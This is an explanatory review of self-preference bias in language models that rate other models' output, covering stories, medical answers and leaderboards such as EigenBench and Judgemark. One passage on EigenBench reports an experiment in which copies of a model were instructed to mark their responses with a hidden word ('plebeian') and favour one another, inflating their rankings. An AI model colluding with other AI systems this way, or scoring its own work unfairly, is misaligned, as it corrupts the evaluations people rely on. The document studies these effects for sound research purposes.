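The model also assumes that raters differ in how high they score but not in how much of the scale they use. If C gives every story a 5, it shows no self-preference, but the diagonal now averages 6.0 and the other cells 5.17, so the estimated bonus rises from 0.5 to 0.83. C appears to favour itself because its stories are the worst of the three and it doesn't mark them down as A and B do. Dropping C as a rater brings the estimate back to 0.5.

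### A blind test without any prose

Chae and colleagues wanted to measure self-preference without the influence of writing style, so they had ten models choose story constraints instead of writing stories. Each model received a list of 200 one-sentence constraints, which described events, characters, settings and styles, and selected 20 as the most useful for a single story. Each model did this 30 times, which gave 300 sets.

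All ten models then scored every set three times, giving 9,000 ratings. The prompt left out who had chosen each set. The models rated each set from 1 to 7 on four criteria: originality, coherence, "tellability" (whether the story would have a point worth telling) and "dimensionality" (whether the constraints depend on one another for their meaning).

The wording of the constraints was the same for every model, so no rater could favour its own phrasing. The sets still differed from model to model. A simple classifier that compared each set with the five most similar ones identified the right model 50.7 percent of the time, versus 10 percent for guessing.

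The raw gap between a model's scores for its own sets and its scores for other models' sets ranged from +1.09 for Kimi K2.6 to −0.90 for Qwen3.6-35B, and seven of the ten gaps were positive. GPT-5.5 (+0.86) and Claude Opus 4.7 (+0.51) also scored their own sets significantly higher, while Grok 4.3 scored its own significantly lower (−0.67). Models differed even more in how harshly they scored. Claude gave other models' sets an average of 3.50, while Mistral Large 3 gave an average of 6.02.

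The quality of Kimi's sets seems to explain at least part of its large average gap, since nearly every rater scored them among the highest. The gap also differed by criterion, with Kimi scoring its own sets 2.28 points higher than other models' sets for coherence but 1.04 points lower for originality.

The self term in the mixed-effects model was +0.181, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.13 to 0.23. The ten raw gaps also average +0.18, so controlling for quality and severity did not shrink the overall figure. Dropping two raters, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, reduced the self term to +0.003. Both barely varied their scores, with at least 81 percent of their ratings on two neighbouring numbers for every criterion.

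Dropping Llama and Mistral made such a difference, even though their own raw gaps were close to zero (+0.04 and −0.08), because they are in the same position as C when it gives every story a 5. The raw gaps of the other eight raters average +0.23. For their self term to be near zero, these eight must have scored Llama's and Mistral's weak sets about a point lower than one another's, which pulled down their average for "others". Llama and Mistral scored those weak sets about as high as everything else, and the mixed-effects model counted the difference as self-preference.

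Chae and colleagues had a good reason to drop raters after seeing their scores, though doing so is usually a warning sign. They also ran a check that kept all ten raters and allowed the self term to differ between them. The average stayed at +0.181, but the confidence interval widened to between −0.08 and +0.44, so the true average could be zero or almost half a point on a seven-point scale. The self term also varied a lot between raters, with a standard deviation of 0.41. The result is good evidence against a strong bias common to all ten models, but it doesn't rule out bias in individual models.

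It is also hard to know how far the result applies to stories. No human readers scored the sets, and a list of constraints has no prose. If models favour their own work mainly because of how it is written, this design removed the cause of the bias along with the confounding factors. (In a second experiment, telling a rater that a set was its own did raise the score, whoever had chosen it.)

### Rankings of medical answers

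Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models rate full written answers and found self-preference in every model. They used two models each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, and 620 questions that practising American doctors had asked while treating patients. Each rater saw all eight answers to a question together, unlabelled and in random order, scored them on five criteria such as accuracy and completeness, and then ranked them from best to worst without ties.

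The main measure compares the ranks, rather than the scores, that different raters gave the same answer. For each answer, the researchers took the average rank from the other seven raters and subtracted the rank given by the model that wrote it. If the other seven put an answer fourth on average and its own model puts it second, the rank bias is +2. The answer's quality cancels out because every rater is ranking the same answer, and differences in severity cancel out because each rater has to use every rank from 1 to 8 exactly once.

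The rank bias averaged +1.22 positions and was positive for all eight raters. Ansari and colleagues also calculated the same difference with scores, and the share of competing answers that each rater ranked below its own. The results for five of the raters show how much the choice of measure matters:

| Rater | Rank bias (positions) | Score bias (0–5 scale) | Competitors ranked below own answer |
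|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +2.94 | +0.32 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | +2.22 | −0.75 | 93.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | +0.97 | +0.02 | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | +0.73 | +0.64 | 30.2% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | +0.32 | 0.00 | 18.8% |

The score bias also depends on how severely a model scores answers in general. Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than other raters did, but still ranked them above almost everyone else's. The last column also depends on the quality of a model's answers. Claude Opus 5 nearly always ranked its own answer first, but the other raters also rated its answers highest. The two Qwen models wrote the weakest answers and ranked them low, though not quite as low as the other raters did.

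A model's rank bias is also limited when the other models already place its answers near the top, because it has little room to move them up. The figures imply that Claude Opus 5 put its own answers at position 1.04 on average and that the others put them at about 2.0, so its bias of +0.97 is almost the largest it could have been. Sol put its own answers at about 1.7 and the others put them at 4.7. So comparing the two biases doesn't show which model more strongly prefers its own answers.

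A rater that moves its own answer up also pushes the other answers down. When all eight raters do this, each answer gets slightly worse ranks from the other seven than neutral raters would have given it. This inflates the measured average bias by a seventh, so +1.22 corresponds to each rater moving its own answer up by about 1.07 positions. The correction is small and does not change the main finding.

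The bias was also hard to remove. When the researchers dropped the five criteria and asked only for a ranking, it was +1.26 on a sample of 100 questions. Hiding the generators' names does little to prevent it, since the bias was slightly higher with the names hidden (+1.24) than with every answer labelled with its generator's name (+1.15) on the same 200 questions.

In a second task, the models played the doctor in 200 simulated consultations. The bias was smaller, between +0.53 and +0.62 depending on how much of the conversation the raters saw. Qwen 3.5 122B ranked first when the raters saw two turns and last when they saw all eight. The share of competitors it placed below itself fell from 72.6 to 29.9 percent, but its rank bias stayed positive.

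Ansari and colleagues looked for family preference as well. Raters placed answers from their own family 1.27 positions higher than raters from other families did. The researchers point out that this average mixes self-preference with family preference, because half of the ratings come from the model that wrote the answer. But the two published averages are enough for a rough separation. Let e be how many positions higher a model places its own answer than raters from other families do, and let s be the same figure for the other model in its family. Then

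(e + s) / 2 = 1.27

e − s / 7 = 1.22

The second equation holds because the related model is one of the seven outside raters in the main measure. Solving the equations gives about 1.4 for e and 1.2 for s. The related model was almost as favourable to the model's writing as the model itself was, so removing only the self-ratings would leave much of the bias.

These results don't show that the raters were wrong. A model that favors a certain kind of medical answer will probably write answers of that kind and therefore rank its own highly. Finding out whether Sol overrates its own answers or the other seven models underrate them requires an independent check, and the doctors' review was still incomplete in September 2026.

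Style may explain the difference between this study and the one by Chae and colleagues, since the medical answers contained each model's own prose and the constraint sets did not. But the medical raters also saw the texts side by side, which tends to magnify differences, while the other raters scored one set at a time. The subject and most of the models were different too.

### Feedback on stories

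*Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth, 2026) reports a matrix for a task closer to creative writing, although its raters compared feedback on stories, not the stories themselves. Small Gemma, Llama and Qwen models wrote the feedback, some with extra training and some without. Larger models from the same three families chose the better of two pieces of feedback on the same story. Because the generators and raters are different models, the diagonal measures the raters' preference for feedback from their own family.

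Each cell shows how much more often a rater chose one family's feedback than the other two raters did, in percentage points, with a tie counted as half a win:

| Rater | Feedback by Gemma | Feedback by Llama | Feedback by Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | +3.80 | −5.07 | +1.26 |
| Llama | −4.15 | +2.63 | +1.52 |
| Qwen | +0.35 | +2.43 | −2.78 |

Two raters chose their own family's feedback more often than the other raters did, and the third chose it less often. The average difference is +1.2 points. Stahl and colleagues call these biases small, and the other comparisons support that description. The Gemma rater favoured its own family's feedback by less than it disfavoured Llama's, and the Qwen rater chose Llama's feedback almost as often as the Llama rater did. Raters evidently differ by several points for reasons unrelated to family, so an average own-family difference this small isn't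 evidence of favouritism.

The matrix also contains less information than nine independent numbers would. Each column must add up to zero, apart from rounding, because every rater is compared with the other two. With only three families, one unusual rater changes the whole table. Researchers need more models to tell whether the diagonal stands out.

### Turning a matrix into a ranking

Most round-robins are run to rank the generators, and the simplest way is to average each column. In the example with A, B and C, the averages are 6.17, 5.17 and 4.17, which gives the right order and the right distances. Severity cancels out because every column contains the same three raters, and the bonuses cancel out too because they are equal. If only one model had a half-point bonus, its average would rise by 0.17 points with three raters and 0.05 with ten.

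Leaving out the self-ratings can make the ranking worse. In the example, the column averages become 5.5, 5.0 and 4.5, half as far apart as before, because A no longer gets a rating from the most generous rater, A itself, and C no longer gets one from the strictest, C itself. With severities of +3, 0 and −3, the averages would be 4.5, 5.0 and 5.5, and the ranking would be reversed.

Differences in severity that large are plausible, since Claude and Mistral were 2.5 points apart on a seven-point scale in the constraint experiment. Losing one rater matters less with ten raters than with three, but estimating each rater's severity and subtracting it first is better. The mixed-effects model can do this without using the self-ratings. Rankings and pairwise comparisons avoid the problem.

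Some leaderboards use only some of the ranked models as raters. In one run of AutoBench, 21 models rated answers from 33 models, producing over 220,000 ratings, so at least 12 of the ranked models were not raters. If such a leaderboard counts self-ratings, any self-preference raises the scores of the models that rate but not those of the others, so its effects no longer cancel out.

### EigenBench and trust weights

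*EigenBench* (Chang, Piff and colleagues, 2025) is meant to rank models on values such as kindness, which, like fiction, has no answer key. It gives more weight to raters that score well themselves, whereas a plain average weights all raters equally.

Two models respond to the same question, often one from AskReddit. A rater comments on each response separately, then compares them on a list of criteria and picks a winner or declares a tie. It does this with the responses in both orders, and contradictory verdicts count as a tie. From many such comparisons, Chang and colleagues estimate the probability that rater i would choose model j's response as the best in the whole group. They call this probability T_ij, the trust of i in j, and each rater's trust values sum to 1.

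The score of model j is then a weighted average of every rater's trust in it:

t_j = t_1 × T_1j + t_2 × T_2j + … + t_N × T_Nj

The weights t_1 to t_N are the scores being calculated, so the method starts with equal weights, calculates the scores, uses them as the new weights, and repeats until the scores stop changing. The final list of scores is the left eigenvector of the matrix T with eigenvalue 1.

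Suppose model A assigns trust values of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to A, B and C, model B assigns 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and model C assigns 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. With equal weights, the scores are 0.400, 0.333 and 0.267. After another round they are 0.413, 0.333 and 0.253, and they settle at 0.417, 0.333 and 0.250. A's score rises slightly because the trust values it assigns, including the one for itself, now have more weight.

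Trust weights can also amplify self-preference. If C puts 0.8 of its trust in itself and 0.1 in each of the others, and A and B each put 0.2 of theirs in C, a plain average gives C a score of 0.40. Weighting by trust raises the score to 0.50.

The method rests on the premise that models whose behaviour fits the criteria better are also better judges of other models. Chang and colleagues accept that this depends on the criteria. They think that kind models are probably better at recognising kindness, but that plainspoken models may be no better than others at recognising plain speech. The premise is doubtful for fiction, since many good editors are not good novelists.

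The researchers tested the method on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Fifteen models chose between one another's answers without seeing the correct ones. The resulting ranking of the models had a Kendall's tau of 0.77 with their true accuracy.

It is much weaker evidence for the weighting, because the highest-scoring model had only about 1.6 times the weight of the lowest, and a plain average would probably have produced a similar ranking. The premise is also more likely to hold for science questions, where choosing the right answer takes much the same knowledge as answering the question.

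The researchers also compared the models' verdicts on kindness with those of seven people, including some of the researchers. They measured the distance between two raters by how much their trust in the same eight models differed. The average distance was 0.313 both between two people and between a person and a model. But the average between people includes each person's distance from themselves, which is zero. Without those zeros it is about 0.37, so the models were slightly closer to people than people were to each other. However, each person judged only about 50 scenarios, and noise in their verdicts would increase the measured distance between them.

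A developer could try to cheat a round-robin by training its models to recognise and favour each other. Chang and colleagues simulated this by telling copies of GPT-4.1 Mini to use the word "plebeian" in their responses and to prefer responses that contained it. They added up to five of these colluding copies to a group of three honest versions of the model. The colluding copies' scores rose quickly as their number grew, although the honest versions kept roughly the same scores relative to one another. The colluding copies didn't always follow their instructions, and the researchers expect that copies that followed them more reliably would dominate the ranking once they were in the majority.

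### Leaderboards for creative writing

The best-known story leaderboard of this kind is Lech Mazur's. According to Epoch AI's *Lech Mazur Writing*, each model in the first version wrote 500 stories of roughly 400 to 500 words. Every story had to include ten assigned elements, such as a character, an object, a setting and a tone. Seven language models scored each story from 0 to 10 on a rubric of 16 questions, and a model's result was its average score. In August 2025, the leaderboard covered 50 models.

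The benchmark has since moved to pairwise comparisons, in which raters see two stories written for the same ten elements and judge which is better and by how much. The project corrects for any tendency to prefer the story that comes first, then combines the results using a method that goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone. The method treats each model's stories as varying in quality around a single rating. The further apart two ratings are, the more often the higher-rated model should win.

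Pairwise comparison removes the effect of a rater's severity, because a rater that scores everything two points too high does so for both stories and the difference stays the same. It also avoids ceiling effects. But it doesn't remove self-preference, and a rater that favours its own model family's style may do so more strongly when it sees that style beside another.

The ratings also have no fixed meaning, because they are centred on zero and so depend on which models are in the pool. Suppose three models have ratings of +2, 0 and −2, and a fourth joins that is as good as the best. The average is now 0.5, so the original three drop to +1.5, −0.5 and −2.5, even though their stories have not changed. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into an index of model capabilities and needs scores on a fixed scale, so it stopped updating its copy and kept the August 2025 results.

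EQ-Bench's *Judgemark* uses the same kind of data as Mazur's leaderboard, but ranks the raters instead of the writers. In an older version, each rater scored a fixed set of creative writing, 19 pieces from each of 19 models, on 36 narrow criteria for good and bad writing. A rater's result is the average of four components, each rescaled from 0 to 1. Two are the Pearson and Kendall correlations between the rater's scores for the 19 models and those models' results elsewhere. The other two measure how widely the rater spreads its scores and how clearly it separates the models.

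Rewarding spread is sensible, but the correlations are harder to defend as a test of literary judgement. They use outside results from EQ-Bench's own test of emotional intelligence and from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on chatbot answers of every kind. A rater can therefore do well by giving higher scores to models that are stronger in general, even if its scores don't reflect how well they write.

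Judgemark also reports how far a rater's scores for its own writing, and for writing by its model family, differ from the predicted scores. EQ-Bench warns that these figures are based on small samples. The figures do not count toward the final result, so a rater can rank first while overrating its own writing.

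## Tests of self-preference with quality held equal

A model that prefers its own text to another model's may be biased, or its text may be better. Either could produce the same raw gaps in a rating matrix. This ambiguity is worst for the strongest models, because a fair rater that writes better than the other models should choose its own work most of the time.

Suppose a model's text is the better one in 80 of 100 comparisons. The model chooses its own text in 72 of those 80, and also in 12 of the 20 where its text is worse. It has chosen itself 84 times, only 4 more than it should have, but it has made 20 mistakes. In 12 of them it gave itself unearned credit, and in the other 8 it overlooked its own merit. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, break the bias down in this way:

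bias = (1 − a) × w − a × (1 − r)

Here a is the share of comparisons in which the model's text is better, r is how often it chooses its own text in those cases, and w is how often it does so when its text is worse. In the example, the bias is 0.2 × 0.6 − 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.04. Because the two kinds of mistake partly cancel, researchers often look at w alone, which requires some way of knowing which text is worse.

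### Questions with an answer key

The simplest way to hold quality equal is to use questions that have right answers. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, had 11 open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families answer 500 maths problems, 1,000 multiple-choice questions and a set of programming tasks. (This is not the team that edited scientific claims.) Each model then compared its answers with those of seven others, ranging from a very small Llama to GPT-4o. It saw every pair in both orders, and the researchers counted contradictory verdicts as a tie.

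Two measures use only the questions that exactly one of the two models got right:

L = P(own answer is right | rater chose its own answer)

H = P(rater chose its own answer | only the other answer is right)

L is the share of self-preference that is legitimate. H, the harmful kind, is the same quantity as w.

On the maths problems, Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer in 55.2 percent of all comparisons. L was 97.3 percent, so its choices of itself were nearly always justified. H was also high, at 86.2 percent, meaning that it usually chose itself even when only the other model was right. Both figures can be high because Qwen was rarely wrong when the other model was right. For example, if a model is right on 90 of 100 contested questions and chooses itself on 88 of those and on 8 of the other 10, L is 92 percent (88 of 96) and H is 80 percent (8 of 10).

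Across the 11 raters, models that were better at a task were also more accurate at rating answers to it, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90, and they chose their own answers more often. However, when their own answers were wrong, stronger models still chose them more often than weaker models did, at least in maths and general knowledge.

The figure of 86.2 percent is less reliable than it looks because it is an unweighted average over seven opponents, and for five of them H was exactly 100 percent, probably from a handful of cases each. Against GPT-4o it was 53.3 percent. H also appears to leave out ties, judging by the published tables. Qwen2.5-3B chose its own answer over GPT-4o's on only six of the 500 maths problems, yet its H of 36.3 percent for that pairing requires at least 29 such choices. If raters had to choose one of the two answers, a rater that only guessed would have an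 H of 50 percent.

### Another model's mistakes

Roytburg and colleagues start from this problem. A model that cannot solve a question may also be unable to recognise the right solution, and it will then often choose its own wrong answer without favouring itself at all. To test for this, they replaced the rater's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and kept the opponent's right answer. Their measure is

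surplus = average of [s(own wrong answer) − s(other model's wrong answer)]

where s is the probability that the rater votes for the wrong answer over the right one, averaged over both orders. For open-ended tasks, an answer counted as "wrong" if outside models preferred the opponent's.

They applied this to four earlier experiments, including the one by Chen and colleagues, with 37,448 comparisons in total. Some of the results, in percent, were:

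| Rater and task | Votes for own wrong answer | Votes for others' wrong answers | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, maths | 32.9 | 37.6 | −4.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, maths | 54.1 | 34.1 | +20.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, general knowledge | 53.9 | 51.1 | +2.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, general knowledge | 65.4 | 42.1 | +23.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, translation | 42.4 | 39.3 | +3.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B, open-ended requests | 43.5 | 20.6 | +22.9 |

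The paper's main result is that uncertainty explains an average of 89.6 percent of measured self-preference. About half of the earlier findings remain statistically significant, with 28 of 54 combinations of rater and task in the full results. The abstract puts the share that remain significant at 51 percent, while the introduction puts the share that lose significance at 50 percent.

The 89.6 percent is an average of percentage reductions, and it matches the results only if the four news-summary combinations are left out. Some of the reductions exceed 100 percent because some raters voted for other models' wrong answers more often than for their own. Calculating the reduction from the averages instead gives a similar figure. Across the same 50 combinations, the average vote for the rater's own wrong answer is 38.8 percent and the average surplus is 4.8 points, a reduction of 88 percent.

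A bigger issue is that the percentage compares the surplus with every vote the rater cast for its own wrong answers, including those that a pure guesser would cast. If a rater votes for its own wrong answers 50 percent of the time and for other models' wrong answers 40 percent of the time, 80 percent of its self-preference counts as "explained", but the 10-point advantage could still decide many close comparisons. The surplus averages about 10 points in the 28 combinations that stay significant.

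The surplus also grows with the size of the rater. On the general knowledge questions, it was 2.8 points for the smallest Qwen model and 10.3, 12.9, 17.1 and 19.3 for successively larger ones. If uncertainty fully explained the preference, swapping the wrong answers should have removed it in large models too.

Agreement about the answer could explain some of this preference. A rater that would answer C will prefer any text that concludes C, and its own wrong answer is more likely to do so than another model's. Roytburg and colleagues checked this by keeping only the replacements that reached the same wrong result as the rater. Three of the stronger raters still preferred their own version, by 7.9 points for Qwen2.5-72B, 11.8 for Qwen2.5-32B and 13.5 for Llama-3.3-70B. The other eight raters showed no such preference. But when the replacements came only from the two models closest to the rater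 in ability, the three margins were 7.9, 3.9 and 2.1 points, with standard errors of 3 to 4. Some of the preference may therefore be for the more plausible mistakes that a strong model makes.

Quality is even harder to match in writing. In the news-summary experiment, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 voted for other models' losing summaries 18 to 23 points more often than for their own. This gap may reflect differences in quality rather than a bias against their own writing, because two summaries can lose to the same opponent by different margins, and the replacements for GPT-4's summaries came from newer models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.1-405B.

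Controlling for quality also casts doubt on a proposed remedy, having the rater reason step by step before its verdict. Chen and colleagues found that this lowered Qwen2.5-7B's H on maths from 56.9 to 19.3 percent. In the controlled test, however, the same model's surplus was 18.9 points with reasoning and 9.4 without it, which suggests that reasoning can make a rater more accurate without making it more even-handed. The 9.4 figure comes from only 29 cases.

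### Answers with nearly equal scores

Most writing has no answer key, so Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, used two reference raters, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to find responses of equal quality. Twenty other models responded to 100 everyday requests. The reference raters scored each response from 0 to 10, and two responses to the same request counted as equal if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25 points.

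Each of the 20 models then compared its own responses with equally good ones, in both orders. The measure is

β = ρ(own) − ρ(others)

where ρ(own) is the share of pairs in which the rater chose its own response both times. For ρ(others), the rater compared two responses by other models, one of which the researchers had designated as the target, and the figure is the share of pairs in which it chose the target both times.

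LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, had the strongest self-preference, with β = 0.741 − 0.434 = +0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest β, at 0.193 − 0.422 = −0.229. Eight models significantly favoured their own responses, nine significantly disfavoured them, and three showed no significant preference either way. The average β over all 20 models was only +0.017.

Yang and colleagues also tested whether the models could recognise the better of two responses whose scores were at least 2.5 points apart. Thirteen models did so at least 80 percent of the time. Six of them favoured their own responses by more than 0.08, four disfavoured them by more than 0.08, and three fell in between. LongCat had the highest accuracy, 87 percent, and the strongest self-preference, while Grok 4 Fast reached 85 percent with almost none. A model can therefore judge quality accurately and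 still be biased about its own responses. It is harder to tell whether more accurate models are less biased, because the 13 models all scored between 81 and 87 percent on 100 pairs each, which is too close to rank them.

Subtracting ρ(others) does not remove the effect of a rater's general taste in style, although the researchers say it does. Every pair of outside responses enters the calculation twice, once with each response as the target, so ρ(others) is always half the share of pairs on which the rater gave a consistent verdict. Suppose a rater prefers bullet points and chooses consistently in 80 percent of pairs. Its ρ(others) is 0.40, the same as for an equally consistent rater that prefers responses without them. If it also writes in bullet points and so chooses its own responses in 60 percent of pairs, β is +0.20. The baseline corrects for inconsistency, but a rater that merely prefers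 the style it writes in will still appear to favour itself.

The equal scores are another weak point, because the reference raters are models too. The rank correlation between their scores was 0.66, and their scores for the same response differed by 0.54 points on average, more than twice the difference that counts as equal. When three human annotators judged whether two responses were equally good, they agreed with the method on 79.8 percent of deliberately difficult pairs. That is respectable, but it leaves many pairs that people would not call equal. Claude's β of −0.229 could mean that Claude underrates its own writing, or that GPT-5 and Gemini overrate it.

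Yang and colleagues then tried to reduce the bias by having raters choose the better response separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and taking the majority choice as the verdict. In four models with strong self-preference, β fell by 31.5 percent on average. Most of this came from LongCat's drop of 69.9 percent. For the other three, β must have fallen by only 10 to 19 percent, depending on how the average was calculated. They did not try the method on models that disfavour their own work, so it is unclear whether it makes raters fairer or just shifts their verdicts against their own work.

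### Related and unrelated raters

Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMEAPE*, added human preferences. Annotators compared 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality, and 12 models rated the same pairs. For each rater and each generator from its family, the measure is

b = (J − H) − (C − H)

where J is how strongly the rater prefers that generator's responses, H is how strongly people do, and C is the average for six unrelated raters.

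Nine of the 12 pairings of rater and generator had a positive b, between 5.2 and 11.0 points. Most of this is family preference, since a model rates its own responses in only two pairings. GPT-4o-mini favoured its own responses by 10.0 points, and Llama-3.3-70B disfavoured its own by 3.2.

If all the terms cover the same comparisons, the human term H cancels out and b equals J − C. This helps because each pair had only one annotator, and mistakes in the labels cancel out too. But b then measures only how much more a rater favours its relative's writing than unrelated raters do, not whose judgments are closer to people's. The unrelated raters also include two small models, Phi-4-mini and Qwen2.5-7B, which gave a usable verdict only 63 and 73 percent of the time, respectively. A rater could differ from this group just because it identifies good responses more reliably.

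Length may explain some of the differences between pairings. GPT-4o-mini favoured its own responses but disfavoured those of the older GPT-4 by 7.0 points. Of the 12 raters, it also favoured long responses the most relative to people. Its own responses were the longest in all six languages it wrote in, and GPT-4's, which appear only in English, were the shortest in that language. GPT-5 favoured long English responses less than people did, and it favoured GPT-4's responses by 11.0 points. Claude Sonnet 4 doesn't fit this explanation. It favoured long responses more than people did, but it also favoured two older Claude models, which both wrote fairly short responses, by 7.6 and 6.3 points.

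### Real bias or artefact

The preferences that survive these controls support the view that self-preference is real. They appear in tests built in different ways, they grow with model size in the Qwen family, and in three strong raters they persist even when both texts make the same mistake. In the medical study by Ansari and colleagues, which used newer models, all eight raters ranked their own answers higher than the other raters did.

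The argument against self-preference is that it shrinks whenever researchers improve the control. Half of the earlier results lost significance after one correction, and the remaining effect may reflect length, plausible mistakes or a preference for a certain style. Nine of 20 models also disfavoured their own writing, which would be odd if models generally favoured themselves.

The conflict looks smaller when all the results are in percentage points instead of shares "explained":

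| Study | Source of the quality control | Average surplus | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roytburg and colleagues (54 combinations) | Answer keys and outside models | +2.9 | −22.8 to +23.3 |
| Yang and colleagues (20 models) | Scores from two reference raters | +1.7 | −22.9 to +30.7 |
| Mikhailov and colleagues (12 pairings) | Verdicts of unrelated raters | +4.2 | −7.0 to +11.0 |

The studies measure different quantities, so their close averages may be partly coincidence. None of them supports a large bias common to all models, but each includes individual raters with a self-preference of 10 points or more. Raw rates greatly exaggerate self-preference, as sceptics argue, but a particular rater may still be unsafe to use on its own work.

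The studies disagree partly because they define self-preference differently. Roytburg and colleagues count only cases in which the rater's answer lost, so a rater that exaggerates the merits of its good answers looks fair. Yang and colleagues include good and bad answers alike, and Mikhailov and colleagues mostly measure family preference. The task matters too. Roytburg and colleagues found an average surplus of about 2 points in maths, 7 on open-ended requests and 11 on questions that test truthfulness. The age of the models may matter most. Chen and colleagues and Roytburg and colleagues mainly tested raters from 2024, and the newest raters in any of the four studies date from late 2025. If the trend in the Qwen family is general, current models could have a larger surplus, but that trend is across model sizes within one generation and may not apply to newer models.

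### How far the tests carry over to fiction

None of the four studies was designed around stories. Chen and colleagues expect the patterns they found to persist in subjective tasks, because the likely causes, such as a preference for familiar phrasing, come from the model rather than the task. This is plausible for style, but favoring a wrong sum because the rater judges it correct has no close equivalent in fiction. The check with identical wrong results is more relevant to stories, since only the text differs.

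Yang and colleagues' data might have helped, because 36 percent of their requests asked for some kind of text generation, but their two breakdowns by task contradict each other. For Gemma-3-27B on text generation, one gives a β of −0.12 and the other +0.117.

Their method could easily be applied to stories, but the results would depend on the reference raters' tastes. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, gave full marks for creativity to all 100 model-written stories in the study by Tutone and colleagues. With Llama as the reference, every pair of those stories would count as equally creative, and a rater that correctly preferred its own better story would look biased. The replacement test has a similar problem because it requires knowing which stories are worse. When two readers agree on only 52 percent of pairs, as in the psychological depth study, the label "worse" is close to random.

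Comparing related with unrelated raters is the easiest test to apply to fiction, since it needs only a shared set of stories and several competent raters. Mikhailov and colleagues also found a larger b for overall quality (5.7 points) and naturalness (5.3), the criteria closest to literary judgement, than for safety (1.7). The test still could not show which raters had better taste.

To test self-preference with quality held equal, researchers would need pairs of stories that human readers like equally, and finding such pairs takes many readers. Suppose 70 percent of readers would prefer the first story of a pair. A group of seven would still split four to three about a third of the time, so a near-even vote from so few readers is weak evidence that two stories are equally good.

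## Experiments on what causes self-preference

Some raters still favour their own text after researchers control for quality. A rater may recognise its own writing, prefer familiar wording, respond to a label that says who wrote the text, or share the generator's tastes because the two models had similar training. The remedy depends on the cause. For example, hiding the author's name helps only if raters respond to names.

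### Recognising its own writing

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng studied self-recognition, a model's ability to tell its own text from others', by training models to get better at it. They had Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 summarise news articles, then showed each model one of its own summaries beside one by another model or a person. One prompt asked which summary the model had written, and another asked which was better. They showed each pair in both orders and averaged the probability that the model gave to its own summary.

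Without extra training, GPT-4 picked out its own summaries 73.5 percent of the time. After training on 500 articles, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did so more than 90 percent of the time. Across the trained versions, preference for their own summaries rose roughly linearly with the ability to recognize them.

Training of any kind might have had this effect, so the researchers also trained models on unrelated tasks, such as comparing the summaries' lengths or vowel counts, or always answering "1". These models' self-preference was also about what their recognition scores predicted.

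The recognition and preference questions both require a choice between two summaries. A model that has learned from hundreds of examples to choose its own summary may do the same on any question about two summaries, and the control tasks don't rule this out because none of them rewarded that choice. Even before the training, GPT-3.5's confidence that it had written a summary correlated with its preference for that summary on individual pairs, with a Kendall's tau of about 0.4. But the model could say it wrote a summary because it prefers it, and Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that the correlation doesn't prove causation.

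Recognition was also much weaker when the models saw one summary at a time. GPT-4 then put the average probability that it had written a summary at 0.04 for its own summaries and 0.20 for Llama 2's. Newer models may do better, but if a rater can't recognise its own writing in this setting, recognition can't be why it favours that writing.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, discussing *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, suggested an explanation for self-preference that doesn't require a model to recognize its own writing. To check the answer to a subjective question, a rater has to answer it too and compare the two answers. Two copies of the same model will tend to give the same answer. In fiction, a model that prefers quiet endings will write them and also score them highly, even if it doesn't recognize the story as its own.

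### Familiar wording

A model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model, meaning that the wording is what the model would expect. To calculate perplexity, researchers take the probability that the model gives to each token in the text, given everything before it:

perplexity = exp(−average of log p(token))

The perplexity is 20 if the model gives every token a probability of 1/20, and 5 if it gives every token a probability of 1/5. Lower perplexity means the text is more familiar to the model.

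Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested whether raters favour familiar text in general. They used 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, each with two responses and a human vote. First they measured self-preference in eight models as

bias = P(rater agrees with people | people preferred its response) − P(rater agrees with people | people preferred the other)

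GPT-4 had the highest bias. It agreed with people in 1,852 of the 1,960 cases (0.945) where they preferred its response, but in only 118 of the 278 cases (0.425) where they preferred the other response, a difference of 0.520.

A fair rater can score almost as high on this measure. Suppose a model's response is better in 90 of 100 pairs, and voters get one pair in ten wrong. They will prefer the model's response in 82 pairs (81 correctly and 1 by mistake) and the other response in 18 (9 correctly and 9 by mistake). A rater that is always right agrees with them on 81 of the 82 but on only 9 of the 18, so its measured bias is 0.49. The assumed error rate is realistic, since two such voters would agree 82 percent of the time, and Zheng and colleagues measured 81 percent on MT-Bench.

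The perplexity test is more informative. For six open models used as raters, the researchers grouped pairs of responses by how much they differed in perplexity, then compared each rater's choices in each group with people's. Most raters tended to choose the response with lower perplexity, meaning the more familiar one, and four did so more strongly than people. The researchers also separated the pairs that included the rater's own response from those that didn't. At the same difference in perplexity, four of the six raters chose their own responses about as often as other models' responses. These four seemed to respond to how familiar the text was, regardless of which model wrote it.

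The researchers could not test whether familiarity explains GPT-4's bias, the largest they found, because GPT-4's perplexities were not available. They also didn't change the perplexity of any text, so they can't rule out that raters prefer familiar text because it is clearer or more conventional.

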